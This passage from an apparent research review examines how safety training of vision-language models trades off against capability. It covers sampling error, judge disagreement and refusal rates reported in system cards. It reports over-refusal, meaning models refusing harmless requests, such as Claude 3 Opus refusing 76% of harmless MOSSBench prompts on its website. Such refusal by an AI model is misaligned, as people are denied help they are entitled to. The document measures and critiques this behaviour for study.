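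Refusals and formatting errors can also look like lost knowledge. GPT-4V refused 1.8% of MMBench's questions, mostly requests to identify celebrities. Counting all of these as correct would raise its score from 74.3% to 76.2%. VisualGLM-6B, an early open model, often didn't follow the required answer format, and its score rose by 23 points when GPT-4 identified which option it had chosen. Formatting probably explains part of the collapse in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's test scores after training on VLGuard. Counting wrong, refused and unreadable answers separately would show how much knowledge a model has lost.

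### How much a small sample can show

Han tested general ability on 300 MMBench questions. The untrained model got 79.0% right and the trained models got between 78.0% and 81.3%, which he describes as unchanged. The usual 95% margin of error for one model is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 · √(0.79 · 0.21/300) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. The untrained model's accuracy on all questions of this kind could therefore be anywhere from about 74% to 84%.

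Comparing the models question by question is more precise, because only the questions where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose that, on a test of 300 questions, training turns 12 right answers into wrong ones and 12 wrong answers into right ones. The net change is zero, with a margin of error of about 1.96 · √24/300, or 3.2 points, so the result would not rule out a loss of 3 points. If answers changed at the same rate, reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,100 questions, nearly all of MMBench.

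A small sample is even less reliable for measuring individual skills. If 300 questions were spread evenly over MMBench's 20 abilities, each ability would have 15. A model could get noticeably worse at reading tables without a clear change in its score.

The same problem affects over-refusal. Four refusals in 100 harmless prompts are compatible with a true rate between 1.6% and 9.8%, using the Wilson interval, which works better than the formula above for small counts. The untrained model's three refusals in 100 give a range of 1.0% to 8.5%. Averaging over three training runs, as Han did, reduces the effect of chance variation in training. But every run is tested on the same 100 prompts, so averaging does not help if those prompts are unusually easy or hard.

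Larger changes are easier to establish. For example, after Shayegani and colleagues' training, refusals on MOSSBench rose from about 46 to 74 of the 300 prompts, assuming the team used them all. Even if we treat the two counts as unrelated samples, they imply a rise of between 3 and 16 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

A developer who wants to claim "no loss" should first decide how large a loss would be acceptable, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If the limit were 2 points, a 300-question test with a margin of error of 3.2 points would be too small, even if the score did not change.

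### The judge changes the measured rate

Free-form replies need a judge to decide whether they are harmful, unlike multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers. Han compared the verdicts of a text judge and an image-reading judge on 200 replies with the labels of one person who had not seen either verdict. He then used those labels to estimate how the person would have judged each model's replies. The table gives the results for models trained with Jev as the scorer.

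| Training | Harm, text judge (%) | Harm, image-reading judge (%) | Harm, estimate from human labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a budget | 12.2 | 21.0 | 13.4 |
| Harm budget of 0.20 | 12.0 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Harm budget of 0.10 | 7.6 | 15.0 | 9.1 |
| Harm budget of 0.10, calibrated scores | 5.7 | 11.8 | 7.2 |

The image-reading judge found far more harm than the text judge, but it raised more false alarms. The human annotator, who also saw the images, agreed more closely with the text judge. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85 for the text judge and 0.71 for the image-reading judge. Because there was only one annotator, the study cannot show how closely two people would have agreed.

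All three columns rank the models in the same order, which strengthens the evidence that tighter budgets reduce harm. The human column adds less support than it appears to, because Han chose the 200 replies according to the judges' labels and used those labels to extend the results to each model. The level of harm remains uncertain. If an operator allowed at most 10% harmful replies on this test, the model trained with an uncalibrated budget of 0.10 would pass under the text judge but fail under the image-reading one.

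*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found a similar problem in a study of 21 text-only models. Its two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, agreed almost perfectly on how much each model over-refused (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (0.356). Most disagreements concerned borderline replies, such as partial help with a disclaimer. The paper reports that a person who checked 50 disagreements sided with Llama 47 times and Qwen 41 times. The two figures can't both be right if the judges disagreed on all 50, so this check doesn't show which judge was better.

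Over-refusal may be harder to judge when images are involved. On MOSSBench, GPT-4V classified 55% of Claude 3 Sonnet's replies as refusals, and 10% of those from mPLUG-Owl2, an open model. Human reviewers put the figures at 65% and 0.7%. GPT-4V counted too few refusals for Claude and too many for mPLUG-Owl2, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the error.

Win rates can also mislead because the judge has to choose even between equally good replies. Suppose the two replies are equally good in 40% of pairs, and the judge picks the longer one in three-quarters of those pairs. If the trained model always writes the longer reply and wins half of the other pairs, its win rate is 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.60, although it is no better than the original. Safe RLHF-V's win rates all come from GPT-4o and could include a similar bias. Presenting each pair in both orders, comparing replies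 of similar length and adding a judge from another developer would help measure it.

### Testing the models that people actually use

Developers publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. To support a claim of no capability loss on images, a system card needs to give separate rates for harmful and harmless requests with images, the number of prompts, and who or what judged the responses. It should also state whether the results describe the model alone or the finished product with its filters.

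Refusal rates can differ greatly between a model's programming interface and its website. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus refused 31% of MOSSBench's harmless requests through its programming interface and 76% through its website. For Gemini, the rates were 35% and 64%. The websites may have used stricter instructions or extra filters, but outsiders could not check.

Outside tests of newer hosted models show that refusals can depend on the kind of answer requested. Shayegani and colleagues turned off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and gave them harmful requests about images. For requests about robot accidents, Claude refused 86.0% of those for a written answer but only 39.6% of those for a location. A general safety instruction raised its refusal rate for the location requests to 65.9%. Gemini refused at most 7.7% of the location requests in any of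 the three test sets. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also the judge in these tests, which is a reason to repeat them with a different judge.

### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

Li and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, a result they call preliminary. Their harmful requests were altered versions of the harmless ones, and they measured safety by refusals. A model that tends to refuse everything therefore refuses many requests of both kinds, so part of the relationship comes from how they measured safety.

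Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 text-only models. On one of their tests, Qwen2.5-7B had low rates of both, while Airavata-7B refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful replies to 12% of harmful ones. However, with only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Comparing different models also doesn't show what happens when a developer makes a particular model safer.

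Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study that question in theory, again for text only. In their main case, a developer trains a model on two datasets at once, minimising

loss on capability data + λ · loss on safety data

They prove that the resulting shortfall in capability is at most

λ · sum over shared prompts of [prompt's share of the safety data · KL(safety replies ‖ capability replies)]

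The shared prompts are those that can occur in both datasets, and KL measures how much the target replies to them differ. Suppose the reply to the question about cleaning a mug with bleach is a refusal in the safety data and an answer in the capability data. The model cannot match both, and the conflict adds to the possible shortfall. If both datasets contain the same reply, the question adds nothing to the shortfall. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero and the theory predicts no loss.

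The formula gives the largest possible loss, so the actual loss may be smaller or even zero. It also assumes that the model can learn the right replies for both datasets exactly, and that training finds the best solution. Real networks use the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt can change the replies to another. For example, training on VLGuard lowered one model's accuracy on school science questions, even though few of those questions overlap with harmful requests.

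Chen and colleagues' experiments give only indirect evidence that overlap matters. The team used Orca, a set of general instructions, in place of safety data, and measured how well Llama-2-7B predicted the replies in each dataset, not how often it refused or gave harmful help. The model lost least on its new task when that task was editing code, which has little in common with Orca, and more when the task was following general instructions.

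If the theory also applies to images, each combination of image and text counts as a separate prompt. Training a model to answer a question when the image is safe and refuse it when the image is dangerous would then create no conflict. But if the model makes little use of the image, the two prompts are effectively the same question with opposite target responses. This could explain why some models refuse in both cases after safety training, and it suggests that better use of the image could reduce the trade-off.

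Some multimodal studies report safety gains without an overall loss of capability. Training on MIS is one example, although its gain in accuracy may come from the larger model that wrote the training replies. SafeGRPO is a stronger example because its developers measured safety, general accuracy and over-refusal, and found that safety improved while the other two hardly changed. If its 20% over-refusal rate on MOSSBench was measured on all 300 prompts, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so these results show that a large trade-off is avoidable on these tests but can't rule out a small one.
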